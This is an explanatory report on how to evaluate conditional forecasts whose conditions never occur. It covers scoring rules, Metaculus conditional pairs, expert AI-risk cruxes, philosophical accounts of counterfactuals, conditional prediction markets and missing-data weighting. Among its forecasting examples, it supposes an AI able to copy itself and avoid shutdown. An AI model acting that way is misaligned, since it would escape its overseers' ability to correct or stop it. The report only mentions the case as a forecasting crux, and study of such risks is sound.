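# Judging the reasoning behind conditional forecasts whose conditions never come about

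## What is a conditional forecast, and what happens to it when its condition fails?

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another event happens. Forecasters in tournaments and on public forecasting websites record these estimates as percentages so that anyone can later compare them with what happened. If the condition is never met, because a law isn't passed or a discovery isn't made, there is no result to compare the forecast with, and the usual practice is to cancel it. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence rely heavily on conditional forecasts, so they have no track record for much of the reasoning behind their numbers.

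A firm may move to a new office. Its manager thinks there is a 60% chance that the average commute will exceed 45 minutes if the firm moves, and a 30% chance if it stays. The move is the *condition* (logicians say antecedent) and the long commute is the *outcome* (the consequent). Moving and staying are the two *branches*, and the manager's linked forecasts of the same outcome, one for each branch, form a *conditional pair*. *Possible Worlds Series*, a post by amanda@ought for the research group Ought, uses the office and commute example and argues that every decision contains an implicit conditional forecast. The percentages here are only for illustration.

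C stands for the condition and U for the outcome. P(U) is the probability of the outcome without any condition. P(U|C), read as "the probability of U given C", is the forecast for the branch where C happens, and P(U|not C) is the forecast for the branch where it doesn't. For the manager, P(U|C) is 60% and P(U|not C) is 30%. If the firm moves, staying becomes the *void branch*, and there will be no result to compare with the 30%.

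### How a forecast earns a score

The most common way to grade a probability is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose the firm moves and the commute does exceed 45 minutes. The manager's 60% then scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Had the commute stayed short, the score would have been 0.36. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (Some authors add the squared gap for "yes" to the squared gap for "no", which doubles all these figures, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* explains.)

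The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they really believe. Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes one that awards the probability placed on whatever turned out to be true, so an 80% forecast earns 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Under that rule, someone who believes 80% expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points from saying 80% but 0.80 from saying 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the same person expects 0.16 from saying 80% and 0.20 from saying 100%, so they do better by stating what they believe. In general, a person who believes p and states q expects a Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p.

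Metaculus, a public forecasting website, uses logarithmic scores instead. They are also proper, and they are more sensitive to differences between forecasts near 0% or 100%, where many estimates of AI risk fall. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic penalties (the negative natural logarithm of the stated probability) are 4.6 and 6.9. Neither rule can score a void branch, because it has no outcome.

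### The rule for conditional pairs

In February 2023 Metaculus began letting users forecast conditional pairs. It calls the condition the "parent" question and the outcome the "child". In Metaculus's (2023) introductory example, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion. Metaculus users gave a 56% chance that Alphabet would fall below that value if Bing reached 5%, and a 44% chance if it did not.

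Only the forecast whose condition matches the parent question's outcome is scored. In Metaculus's example, Bing falls short of 5% and Alphabet's value drops anyway, so the "if not" forecast is scored like an ordinary question that resolved "yes". Under the Brier score, that forecast of 44% would score (0.44 − 1)² = 0.31. The 56% "if yes" forecast would not be scored. Two users who entered 99% and 1% for the case where Bing succeeds would get the same score if their "if not" forecasts were the same.

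A conditional pair is meant to show how a forecaster thinks one event affects another. Metaculus notes that two people can agree about Bing's prospects and about Alphabet's while holding very different views of how one affects the other. Suppose both give Bing a 50% chance of reaching 5% and Alphabet a 50% chance of falling. One might put Alphabet's chance of falling at 56% if Bing reaches 5% and 44% if it doesn't, while the other puts it at 90% and 10%. The second person thinks Bing's success matters far more, but only the conditional forecasts show this disagreement. Because Bing will either reach 5% or not, only one of each person's two conditional forecasts can be checked against the outcome, so we can't directly test how much difference Bing made.

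A platform could not fix this by changing its rules. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *CruxBench*, which measures how good language models are at proposing informative questions. They compared prediction-market prices just before and just after the answer to each proposed question became known. The later price shows what traders believe on the branch that occurred, but not what they would have believed on the other branch, so the informativeness of a single question cannot be calculated from the one outcome observed. Dai and colleagues instead took an average over 293 forecasting questions, which is enough to rank the models but does not show what traders would have believed on any individual missing branch.

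### Why AI risk forecasts come with conditions

Many forecasters estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is without attaching conditions. But such outcomes usually have deadlines decades away, and a bare "5% by 2100" gives a policymaker nothing to watch for in the meantime. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with climate change. Nobody can settle soon whether more than two billion people will die or lose their homes because of it by 2100. The average global temperature in 2040 is much easier to settle, and knowing it would remove some of the uncertainty about the larger question. McCaslin and colleagues call the distant question the "ultimate question", hence the letter U, and they interviewed experts to build trees of nearer events leading up to it.

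Their employer, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), had used the same idea to study a disagreement about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how FRI brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. FRI asked both groups to look for *cruxes*, nearer-term questions whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe. Nearly all the cruxes were due to be resolved by 2030. For each one, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and then the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes".

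The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that the institute ran in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and at 2% if it is slow. (A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years.) The difference between the two forecasts implies how much the speed of progress matters, but at least one of their conditions will not come about.

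### Three ways to go without a score

The FRI survey illustrates how forecasts can go unscored for quite different reasons. If progress up to 2030 is slow, the condition "rapid progress" has failed and the 10% forecast is void.

If progress is rapid, the 10% forecast still applies, but its outcome is not due until 2100, when most of the experts who gave it will be dead. The same experts also gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 in the rapid scenario, and that forecast could be scored within a few years. Metaculus hosts a series of AI-risk questions based on FRI's interviews, including four conditional pairs, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) gives the series' end date as 1 July 2100.

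The remaining obstacle is that some outcomes would leave nobody to score the forecast. The ultimate question in the Metaculus series is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. If it does, there will presumably be no website and no forecasters. In practice only a "no" could ever be recorded, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should say 0% whatever the real danger. Rosenberg and colleagues' study defines existential catastrophe to include both extinction and a collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps humanity below a million people, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Such a collapse could not be confirmed until those million years had passed.

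Distant deadlines and unsurvivable outcomes also make it hard to know whom to trust about AI risk, but they concern the outcome U and would affect a forecast with no condition just as much. The subject here is the failure of the condition C. Waiting does not solve this problem, since even in 2100 no one will be able to observe what would have followed from an event that never took place. The problem can also affect forecasts about ordinary, near-term matters such as Alphabet's share price, so researchers can study it on everyday questions where the other two obstacles are absent.

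### Two forecasters

The rest of this report uses an example from Rosenberg and colleagues with two forecasters, one concerned about AI and one sceptical. U is the event that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and C is a crux that each forecaster considers 20% likely.

| Forecaster | P(U) | P(C) | Chance of U if C happens | Chance of U if C fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
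| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The concerned forecaster's estimate of the risk falls to a quarter of its earlier value if C happens and rises by almost five percentage points if it doesn't. The sceptic's estimate more than triples if C happens and falls by more than half if it doesn't.

The crux in each row is illustrative. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the numbers to show how informative a typical participant's best crux was, and did not attach them to any particular event. It is more natural to give each forecaster a different C than to imagine them reacting in opposite ways to the same news. The study contains real cruxes that could stand in for each. One was whether highly respected alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) would change their minds about AI risk. The concerned group's median forecasts put the chance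 of this at 20%, and the risk of catastrophe at 6% if it happened and about 32% if it did not, which is close to the first row. Another was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics' median risk of catastrophe was 1% if so and 0.1% if not, so the finding would be bad news, as in the second row, although they thought it only 1% likely. The concerned group's median risk barely differed, at 25% if so and 23% if not.

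Suppose that 2030 arrives and C has not happened, an outcome both forecasters thought 80% likely. The 6.2% and 3.37% forecasts, which showed that C would have moved each person a long way, are now void. The 29.7% and 0.41% forecasts remain open until 2100. FRI did not ask participants for these "if not" figures. It asked only for the probability of catastrophe if the crux came true, and calculated the rest from their other answers. For the concerned forecaster, the 20% branch contributes 0.20 × 6.2 = 1.24 percentage points to the overall 25%. The other 23.76 points must come from the 80% branch, and 23.76 / 0.80 = 29.7. So when a crux fails in a study like this one, the only conditional forecast left is one that the researchers calculated, not the one that the participant gave.

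Conditions usually fail. Rosenberg and colleagues list median probabilities for 37 cruxes. The sceptics' median was below 50% for 35 of them, and the concerned group's for 32. If the participants were even roughly right about those odds, most of the conditional forecasts FRI collected from them will never be scored.

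## What would it mean for a forecast about an unrealised branch to be right?

The concerned forecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6.2% if C happened, and C did not happen. Anyone who calls that forecast good or bad must therefore compare it with something other than an outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) separates a conditional forecast's correctness for conditions that people can observe from its correctness for "counterfactual" conditions that they cannot. Philosophers and statisticians have suggested several things that a counterfactual forecast could be correct about, and the same forecast can pass by one standard and fail by another.

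### Called-off bets

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) explains that a conditional probability is the price of a similar ticket that is refunded if the condition fails. The concerned forecaster would pay 6.2 cents for a ticket on catastrophe given C, and someone else might pay 95 cents for the same ticket. If C fails, both get their money back, so neither gains or loses anything.

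De Finetti held that "If C, then U" is true when both happen, false when C happens without U, and void when C doesn't happen. (*De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals* (2019) quotes his French word for the third value, "nulle".) On this view a void forecast has no hidden answer, so a website that leaves it unscored isn't ignoring anything. A judge can still ask whether the price fits the forecaster's other prices, because someone whose prices are inconsistent will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But the void branch adds nothing to that check. *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) follows de Finetti in discarding the called-off case when testing for coherence.

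This is a good account of what someone commits to by stating a conditional probability, but it leaves out part of how people judge expertise. Suppose a doctor tells Fred that an operation has a 90% chance of curing him, a quack tells him 5%, and Fred declines the operation. If the doctor and the quack had bet on their forecasts, both would get their money back, but few people would conclude that neither had been wrong.

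### The chance, and the evidence for it

The example of the doctor and Fred comes from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's *Counterfactuals* (2008), which also gives a simpler case. A bag contains balls of several colours, and 90% of the red ones have a black spot. Before the draw, one person says that a red ball would have a 90% chance of having a spot, and another says 30%. The ball drawn is blue, so both forecasts are void, but anyone can count the balls in the bag and see that the first person was right. Both forecasts were estimates of an objective chance, which existed whether or not anybody drew a red ball.

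This standard also gives "near" and "far" an exact meaning. If p is the true chance, the (q − p)² term in the expected Brier score measures how far a forecast of q was from it. For the person who said 30%, that is (0.3 − 0.9)² = 0.36. The calculation requires p but no outcome. A doctor can estimate p from the records of similar patients. There are no such records for a catastrophe following a first-of-its-kind event, and perhaps no definite p. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* sorts theories of rational choice by how much they assume is settled about options nobody took. The theories of Robert Stalnaker and of Gibbard and Harper assume a definite outcome for each option. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms assume only a definite chance, while Sobel and Joyce allow that even the chance may be indefinite.

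Chances also change from day to day, so a judge has to choose which date's chance to use. Edgington gives the example of a traveller whose car breaks down on the way to the airport. The missed plane crashes in a rare accident that had nothing to do with who was aboard. Suppose someone had said beforehand, for no good reason, "If you catch that plane you will be killed." The chance of that was very small at the time, yet Edgington notes that we would be inclined to say the speaker was right. Edgington's explanation is that in hindsight people start from the chance as it stood while the condition was still possible, then add later facts, such as the crash, that bear on the outcome and that the condition would not have affected. Someone reviewing a 2023 forecast in 2035 must decide whether to add twelve years of such facts.

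It may seem unfair to mark a forecaster down for missing what nobody could have known. The alternative is to ask whether the evidence available at the time supported the forecast. In ordinary speech, we already distinguish this kind of support from chance. Edgington points out that an investor fooled by a swindler says "I thought it was very probable that I would make a fortune", not "It was very probable". The chance was never high, though the investor's evidence may have suggested that it was.

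On the evidence standard, however, two people can both be right while giving opposite forecasts. Edgington's *Indicative Conditionals* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001, since revised) gives an example from Timothy Williamson. Warning lights at a nuclear plant are connected to a detector. If the detector works, every light is red when the core is overheating and green when it isn't. If the detector is broken, each light is red or green at random. One engineer sees only the east light, which is red, and reports that if the detector is working, the core is overheating. Another sees only the west light, which is green, and reports that if the detector is working, the core is not overheating. Neither has made a mistake. Their controller, who trusts both, can infer that the detector is broken, so both conditionals are void. Given what each engineer saw, the first was right to put the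 probability of overheating, if the detector was working, at 100%, and the second was right to put it at 0%. Yet the core was either overheating or not, and a working detector would not have changed that, so only one of them was right about what the core would have been doing if the detector had worked.

### "If it did" and "if it had"

Changing the tense of an "if" sentence can change the probability it deserves. The philosopher Ernest Adams made the point in 1970 with a pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy, which run roughly as follows:

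- If Oswald didn't shoot the president, somebody else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot the president, somebody else would have.

"If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" deserves a probability close to 100%, because Kennedy was certainly shot. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" deserves a low one, unless a second gunman was waiting. Philosophers call the first an *indicative* conditional and the second a *counterfactual*. In Edgington's view, both express conditional probabilities, but from different standpoints. The first draws on everything we know now, including the fact that somebody killed Kennedy. For the second, we return to 1963, before the shot, and ask how likely it was that someone else would kill Kennedy if Oswald didn't.

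A reviewer of void forecasts can easily confuse what happened if the condition was met with what would have happened if it had been. Suppose C was that a testing organisation would find, by 2030, an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and by 2031 none has reported one. "If an organisation did find one" now suggests a cover-up, which is alarming in itself. "If an organisation had found one" suggests a public announcement in the late 2020s, with time for governments to react. The forecaster was looking ahead to that announcement, so the second question is the fair one. Edgington's doctor makes the same shift from "will" to "would have". He tells Fred that he very probably will be cured if he has the operation. After Fred refuses, the doctor says, with no new information, that Fred very probably would have been cured if he had had it.

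Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that such a sentence is true if the outcome occurs in the possible world where the condition holds and which otherwise differs as little as possible from ours. Lewis thought that several worlds could be equally close, and counted the sentence true only if the outcome occurs in all of them. For Lewis, the closest worlds normally share our history until shortly before the condition, depart from it inconspicuously, and then follow our laws of nature. If either account worked for forecasts, it would supply the yes-or-no outcome that an unrealised branch lacks.

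Lewis's account works badly when the outcome is uncertain. Some of the closest worlds in which Fred has the operation are worlds where it fails, so the account makes "Fred would have been cured" false, which is Edgington's main objection. "Fred would not have been cured" is false as well. A judge who scored the doctor against these verdicts would give the 90% forecast of a cure a Brier score of 0.81, which is very poor. The best score would go to someone who put 0% on both cure and no cure, which no coherent forecaster can do.

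Another problem with Stalnaker's version is that similarity to the actual world is a poor guide to what was likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with 100 straws, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. If a straw drawn at random is longer than 10 cm, the chance that it is shorter than 15 cm is 10%, because only one of the ten longer straws is. But Stalnaker's account makes the conditional "if the straw is longer than 10 cm, it is shorter than 15 cm" 91% likely to be true. There is a 90% chance of drawing a 10 cm straw, and the smallest change that would make that straw longer than 10 cm turns it into the 11 cm one. The other 1% is the chance of drawing the 11 cm straw itself.

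Edgington would keep the relevant worlds but ask how probable the outcome is across them, instead of whether it occurs in all of them or in the closest. Fred's 90% can then be right again. But this also makes "what would have happened" a chance again, so the judge still has to find p.

### Why there is no hidden answer key

Lewis proved in 1976 that no statement, however complicated, has a probability that matches the conditional probability whatever a person believes. If there were such a statement, a judge could investigate whether it was true and score the void forecast like any other. Philosophers call Lewis's proof his *triviality result*, because the match is possible only for someone whose beliefs are too simple to be of interest.

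An argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia, different from Lewis's own proof, can be adapted to this example. Suppose X exists for "if C, then U".

1. X might be true whenever C fails. Then X is at least as probable as C's failure. The concerned forecaster gives C an 80% chance of failing, so they would have to give X at least 80%. Their conditional forecast is 6.2%.
2. Otherwise X can be false when C fails. Take someone who has ruled out only one thing, that C happens without U. They must be certain of U given C. But they think C may fail, and X may then be false, so they can't be certain of X.

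The numbers differ in both cases, but conditional forecasts still have meaning. Edgington compares them to sentences with "most". "Most red balls have spots" is a meaningful claim, but it concerns only the red balls and can't be rewritten as a claim about most things in the bag. Lewis ruled out a single proposition X that could serve as the answer key for all forecasters. His proof left open a different X for each state of belief, but scoring forecasters against different propositions wouldn't let us compare them.

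### Learning that C happened, or bringing it about

So far "if C" has meant "supposing C happens", for whatever reason. A policymaker usually wants to know what follows from making C happen. Statisticians write the probability of U as P(U|C) in the first case and P(U|do(C)) in the second, where do(C) means that somebody sets the condition from outside.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue against conditional prediction markets in *Reciprocal Scoring*, with a mask mandate as the condition. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* discusses their argument. Governments adopt mandates when a pandemic is bad, so deaths can be higher where there is a mandate even if mandates save lives. The numbers below are invented.

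| | Severe strain | Mild strain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this strain arrives | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the government then adopts a mandate | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of high deaths with a mandate | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of high deaths without one | 70% | 20% |

The mandate cuts the chance of high deaths by ten percentage points whichever strain arrives. But someone who learns only that there is a mandate should think the strain is 80% likely to be severe, which makes the chance of high deaths 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50%. Someone who learns that there is no mandate should think a severe strain is 20% likely, which makes it 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30%. A careful forecaster would give these two figures, and a hasty reader would conclude from them that mandates cause deaths. If a coin toss decided on the mandate instead, the decision would reveal nothing about the strain. The chance of high deaths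 would then be 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35% with a mandate and 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45% without.

A pause in training the most advanced AI models has the same structure. Governments seem most likely to impose one after a frightening incident. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that such an incident has a 20% chance of happening, and that governments impose a pause 60% of the time if it happens and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Suppose also that a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15% if the incident happens and from 4% to 3% if it doesn't. Then P(U|pause) is 12% and P(U|no pause) is about 5.5%, even though imposing a pause would cut the overall risk from 7.2% to 5.4%. The bias could also run the other way. If only unusually competent and cooperative governments would manage a pause, a pause would be evidence of lower risk for reasons that have little to do with its effects.

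Which reading is correct depends on what the forecast is for. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group thought catastrophe much less likely if respected alignment researchers changed their minds about AI risk. This makes sense only if the change of mind is treated as evidence about the risk, since paying the researchers to say they had changed their minds would not reduce it. P(U|C) is the right quantity for a crux like this, but a government considering a training pause needs P(U|do(C)). The latter is harder to check even when C happens, because people usually have reasons for bringing C about, and those reasons are hard to separate from C's effect on U. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) note in *ForecastBench-Sim* that real-world tests can't ordinarily score such forecasts because only one history occurs, so they use a simulator that can run both branches.

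### Can conditional markets guide decisions?

In a conditional prediction market, people trade de Finetti's refundable tickets. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1999 that organisations could use such markets to make decisions. A company would open one market on its future share price if it fires its chief executive and another on the price if it doesn't, then compare the two. Hanson calls government on this principle *futarchy*. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objected in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that the prices have all the problems of observational studies. In one play-money market, traders put the chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and their other prices implied 5.4% if it did not. They may have feared clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft, but a declaration would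 also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and likely to do other dangerous things.

Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that letting the market make the decision also fails, even though no leader's hidden motives then come into it. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy tickets on each coin. When trading closes, somebody flips the coin with the higher-priced tickets. Those tickets pay $1 for heads, and holders of the other coin's tickets get refunds. A is the better coin to flip, but a trader who expects others to find out the truth about B should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the ticket will pay out, and if it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

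Dynomight also presents a theorem that if low prices cancel the market, no payout formula can make traders always bid what they believe. Two traders may agree about everything that happens when the market goes ahead and disagree only about what would have happened had it been cancelled. Their expected payouts are identical, so they will pay the same price, and the market price won't reflect their disagreement.

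Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), accepts that prices in the coin example are badly biased, but replies that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and someone then uses it to decide. If traders know everything the decision-maker knows at the time of the decision, they learn nothing new from it, and the price reflects the effect of the choice. So Hanson would let insiders trade and have decision-makers announce the timing just before they decide. Making some decisions at random also works, as Dynomight agrees, though Dynomight would not want NATO to decide on no-fly zones that way.

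Bolton Bailey ran the coin example as a real market, with the truth about B due to come out 24 hours before the close. Before it came out, traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. Dynomight conceded that the prices were right by the close, but devised a version in which the bias can last to the end. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1-in-30 chance that the truth about B comes out. Until one of these happens, a ticket on B is worth about 74 cents, because B is flipped unless traders learn in time that it always lands tails. In response, Hanson proposes holding a fresh market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option beside A and B.

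A commenter under Dynomight's post gave another argument for Hanson's side. A trader whose own bid would push B into first place can't rely on others having checked the coin, so they have no reason to bid above their honest estimate. The option with the highest price might then still be the best one. But the commenter conceded that this applies only to options with a real chance of being chosen, and that prices need not be accurate for unlikely conditions, which are the ones most likely to end up void.

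Hanson's remedies suit a board that will vote on a known date. They are much harder to apply to a training pause, where the forecast may come years before the decision, governments may act on secret intelligence, and nobody can say in advance when they will decide. Price, information and decision then come in exactly the order that Hanson warns against. For forecasts of that kind Dynomight's advice is the safer one: treat them like observational statistics, as evidence to weigh with suspicion. (Traders who bid in order to sway the decision are a separate worry.)

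### Stating the standard

Suppose that in the pandemic example a forecaster gave a 50% chance of high deaths if there was a mandate, and then the mild strain arrived and the government adopted no mandate. For de Finetti, the bet is off and there is nothing to grade. Judged by the chances and the evidence at the time, 50% was exactly right as a forecast of what to expect on hearing of a mandate, but 15 points too high as an estimate of what imposing one would lead to. With Edgington's hindsight, it was 40 points too high, because the strain turned out to be mild and a mandate would not have changed that. For Lewis, it is false that deaths would have been high and also false that they would not have been. Before calling the 50% good or bad, a reviewer has to say which standard they are using and whether "if" meant hearing of a mandate or imposing one.

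## What is lost when only the branch that happens is scored?

One of the first conditional pairs on Metaculus, in February 2023, asked whether the Democrats would win the 2024 US presidential election if the United States defaulted on its debt by 2024, and whether they would win if it didn't. The country did not default, so under Metaculus's rule only the "if not" forecast could be scored. When a condition is unlikely, that forecast is almost the same as an ordinary forecast of the election. Suppose someone gave a default a 2% chance, and gave the Democrats a 20% chance of winning after a default and 50% otherwise. Their forecast without any condition would be 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 50 = 49.4%, only 0.6 points below the 50% that was scored. Whatever they knew about how voters react to a financial crisis went into the 20% forecast, which was not scored.

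### The price of a careless answer

A short calculation gives the size of the loss. In the expected Brier score, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², the last term is the cost of stating q instead of p. Call the error e, so that this cost is e². In a conditional forecast, the forecaster pays it only if C happens:

expected cost = P(C) × e² + P(not C) × 0 = P(C) × e²

An error of 30 percentage points has a squared error, e², of 0.09. When the forecast is scored only if C happens, the expected penalty for that error is P(C) × e², which is 0.045 if C is 50% likely and 0.0018 if C is 2% likely. The rule is still proper, because any error adds to the expected penalty as long as C has some chance of happening. But the same formula also applies to honest mistakes. If a week of research would have produced the figure p, and a hasty forecaster misses it by e, the research would have improved their expected score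 by only P(C) × e².

A forecaster with limited time who wants the best expected score should therefore work on the likely branch. If the condition has a 2% chance, cutting the error on the unlikely branch from 30 points to 10 lowers the expected penalty by 0.02 × (0.09 − 0.01) = 0.0016. Cutting the error on the likely branch from 6 points to 4 lowers it by 0.98 × (0.0036 − 0.0016), or just under 0.0020, so the 2-point improvement helps the score more than the 20-point one.

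Scoring only the branch that happens gives little weight to forecasts with unlikely conditions, which is a problem for AI risk. The sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues thought it only 1% likely that a testing organisation would find an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. At that probability, a 30-point error about the danger following such a finding adds only 0.0009 to the expected penalty, yet a government would need the forecast most after that kind of finding.

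Rare conditions also make it hard for anyone else to tell a careful forecaster from a careless one. Suppose that on many unrelated questions the true chance of U given C is 60%, and that one forecaster always says 60% and another always says 30%. When C happens, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.33 if U follows and worse by 0.27 if it doesn't. The average advantage is 0.09, but individual results vary so much that it takes about 43 scored branches for the advantage to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Getting 43 scored branches takes about 85 questions if each condition is 50% likely and more than 2,100 if each is 2% likely.

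Betting on a conditional forecast doesn't get it scored when the condition fails. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes the software behind two markets in which people could trade on one event given another. Traders changed a probability directly, and an automated market maker paid them by a logarithmic rule. If C failed, a trade on P(U|C), the probability of U given C, was void, as in de Finetti's conditional bets.

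Suppose a trader thinks U has a 60% chance if C happens, and moves the market from 30% to 60%. With a scale factor of 100 points, they win 100 × ln(60/30) = 69 points if U follows C and lose 100 × ln(70/40) = 56 if it doesn't. Their expected gain is about 19 points if C happens, so it is 9.6 points overall when C is 50% likely and 0.4 when C is 2% likely. However unlikely the 56-point loss is, they must hold enough points in reserve to cover it. A trader who also bets on the opposite branch can use one reserve for both bets, since only one of them can lose. That frees some points for other trades, but the expected gain from thinking about the unlikely branch is still 0.4 points.

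There is some reason to doubt that forecasters will work hard on the 2% branch out of pride alone when the incentive is this small. One of the two markets, SciCast, covered science and technology, and its users played mainly for points. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that small payments for activity produced dramatic spikes in activity, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because people who trade more for money don't necessarily think harder for it.

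### Why the scored branches are not a fair sample

If we judge forecasters' overall skill only by the branches that get scored, we treat the void branches as missing data. Whether researchers can safely ignore missing data depends on why it is missing.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named a similar difficulty in testing algorithms against human decision-makers. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that defendant on bail. Suppose two defendants have identical files, but one arrives with an employer willing to vouch for him, and the judge releases him and jails the other. An algorithm that uses only the files will give both men the same risk, but it can be tested only against the outcome for the released man, who is the more reliable of the two. Across thousands of cases, the algorithm's estimates for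 people like the jailed man could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

Scoring only the branch that happens can hide one kind of error but not the opposite kind. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) reports finding this while advising a company on small loans. When loan officers approved an application that the algorithm would have refused, the company could see from the repayment records who was right. When the officers refused an application that the algorithm would have approved, there was no loan and so no record. The company could therefore check whether the algorithm was too strict, but not whether it was too lenient.

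Events, rather than a judge, determine which branch of a conditional forecast is scored. This is not a problem for any single question, because if C happens, U follows with probability P(U|C), which is what the forecaster was asked to estimate (the effect of bringing C about is a separate question). It becomes a problem when someone averages the scores and treats the result as the forecaster's skill on all branches, including the unscored ones. In most scored branches, no law passed, no default occurred and no laboratory announced a breakthrough. A forecaster can do very well on those by assuming that next year will resemble this year, but the same assumption could produce terrible forecasts on the other branches.

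An evaluator can put limits on an algorithm's performance without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the limits come from supposing first that every borrower with an unobserved outcome would have defaulted, and then that every one would have repaid. The gap between the limits grows with the share of cases that the algorithm would have approved but the officers refused.

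A forecaster's average score can be bounded in the same way, but the limits are too wide to be much use. Suppose someone makes 100 conditional forecasts, 30 of the conditions happen, and the Brier score on those 30 averages 0.15. On each of the 70 void branches, the forecaster gave U a 20% chance. Those forecasts would have scored 0.04 each if U would never have followed, and 0.64 each if it always would have. The overall average therefore lies between 0.07, which is excellent, and 0.49, which is much worse than answering 50% to everything.

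Lakkaraju and colleagues get further with bail because some judges release more defendants than others, so lenient judges' cases include outcomes that would have gone unobserved under stricter judges. Their method, called contraction, starts with the defendants a lenient judge released and removes those the algorithm rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares the rate at which the remaining defendants fail to appear with the rate among those the stricter judge released. No equivalent comparison is possible for the US debt, because there is no otherwise similar case in which the country defaulted.

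### Counting the rare branches more heavily

Survey statisticians routinely correct for underrepresented groups by giving their members more weight. If members of a group had a 10% chance of being sampled, each one sampled counts ten times, to stand for the nine who weren't. A conditional forecast has a P(C) chance of being scored, so an evaluator can multiply its score by 1/P(C), a method known as *inverse-probability weighting*. This also restores the incentive to be accurate, at least on average. An error of e now receives a penalty of e²/P(C) with probability P(C), so the expected penalty is e², as in an ordinary forecast.

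Suppose a generalist and a specialist each answer the same 100 conditional pairs, and every condition has a 10% chance. Ten conditions happen and 90 fail. These scores are invented, and lower is better:

| | Average score on the 90 "if not" branches | Average score on the 10 "if yes" branches | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 0.20 |
| Specialist | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.132 | 0.14 |

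The generalist is ahead on the plain average, but the specialist wins comfortably on the weighted average. The weighted average counts each of the 90 ordinary branches 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times and each of the 10 unusual ones 10 times, so that each group represents all 100 branches of its kind, including the void ones.

This works only if the ten conditions that happened were typical of the hundred, and they might not be. Perhaps conditions tend to come about in the cases that everyone understood best, where the consequences were also easy to foresee. The weighted average would then overstate both forecasters' skill.

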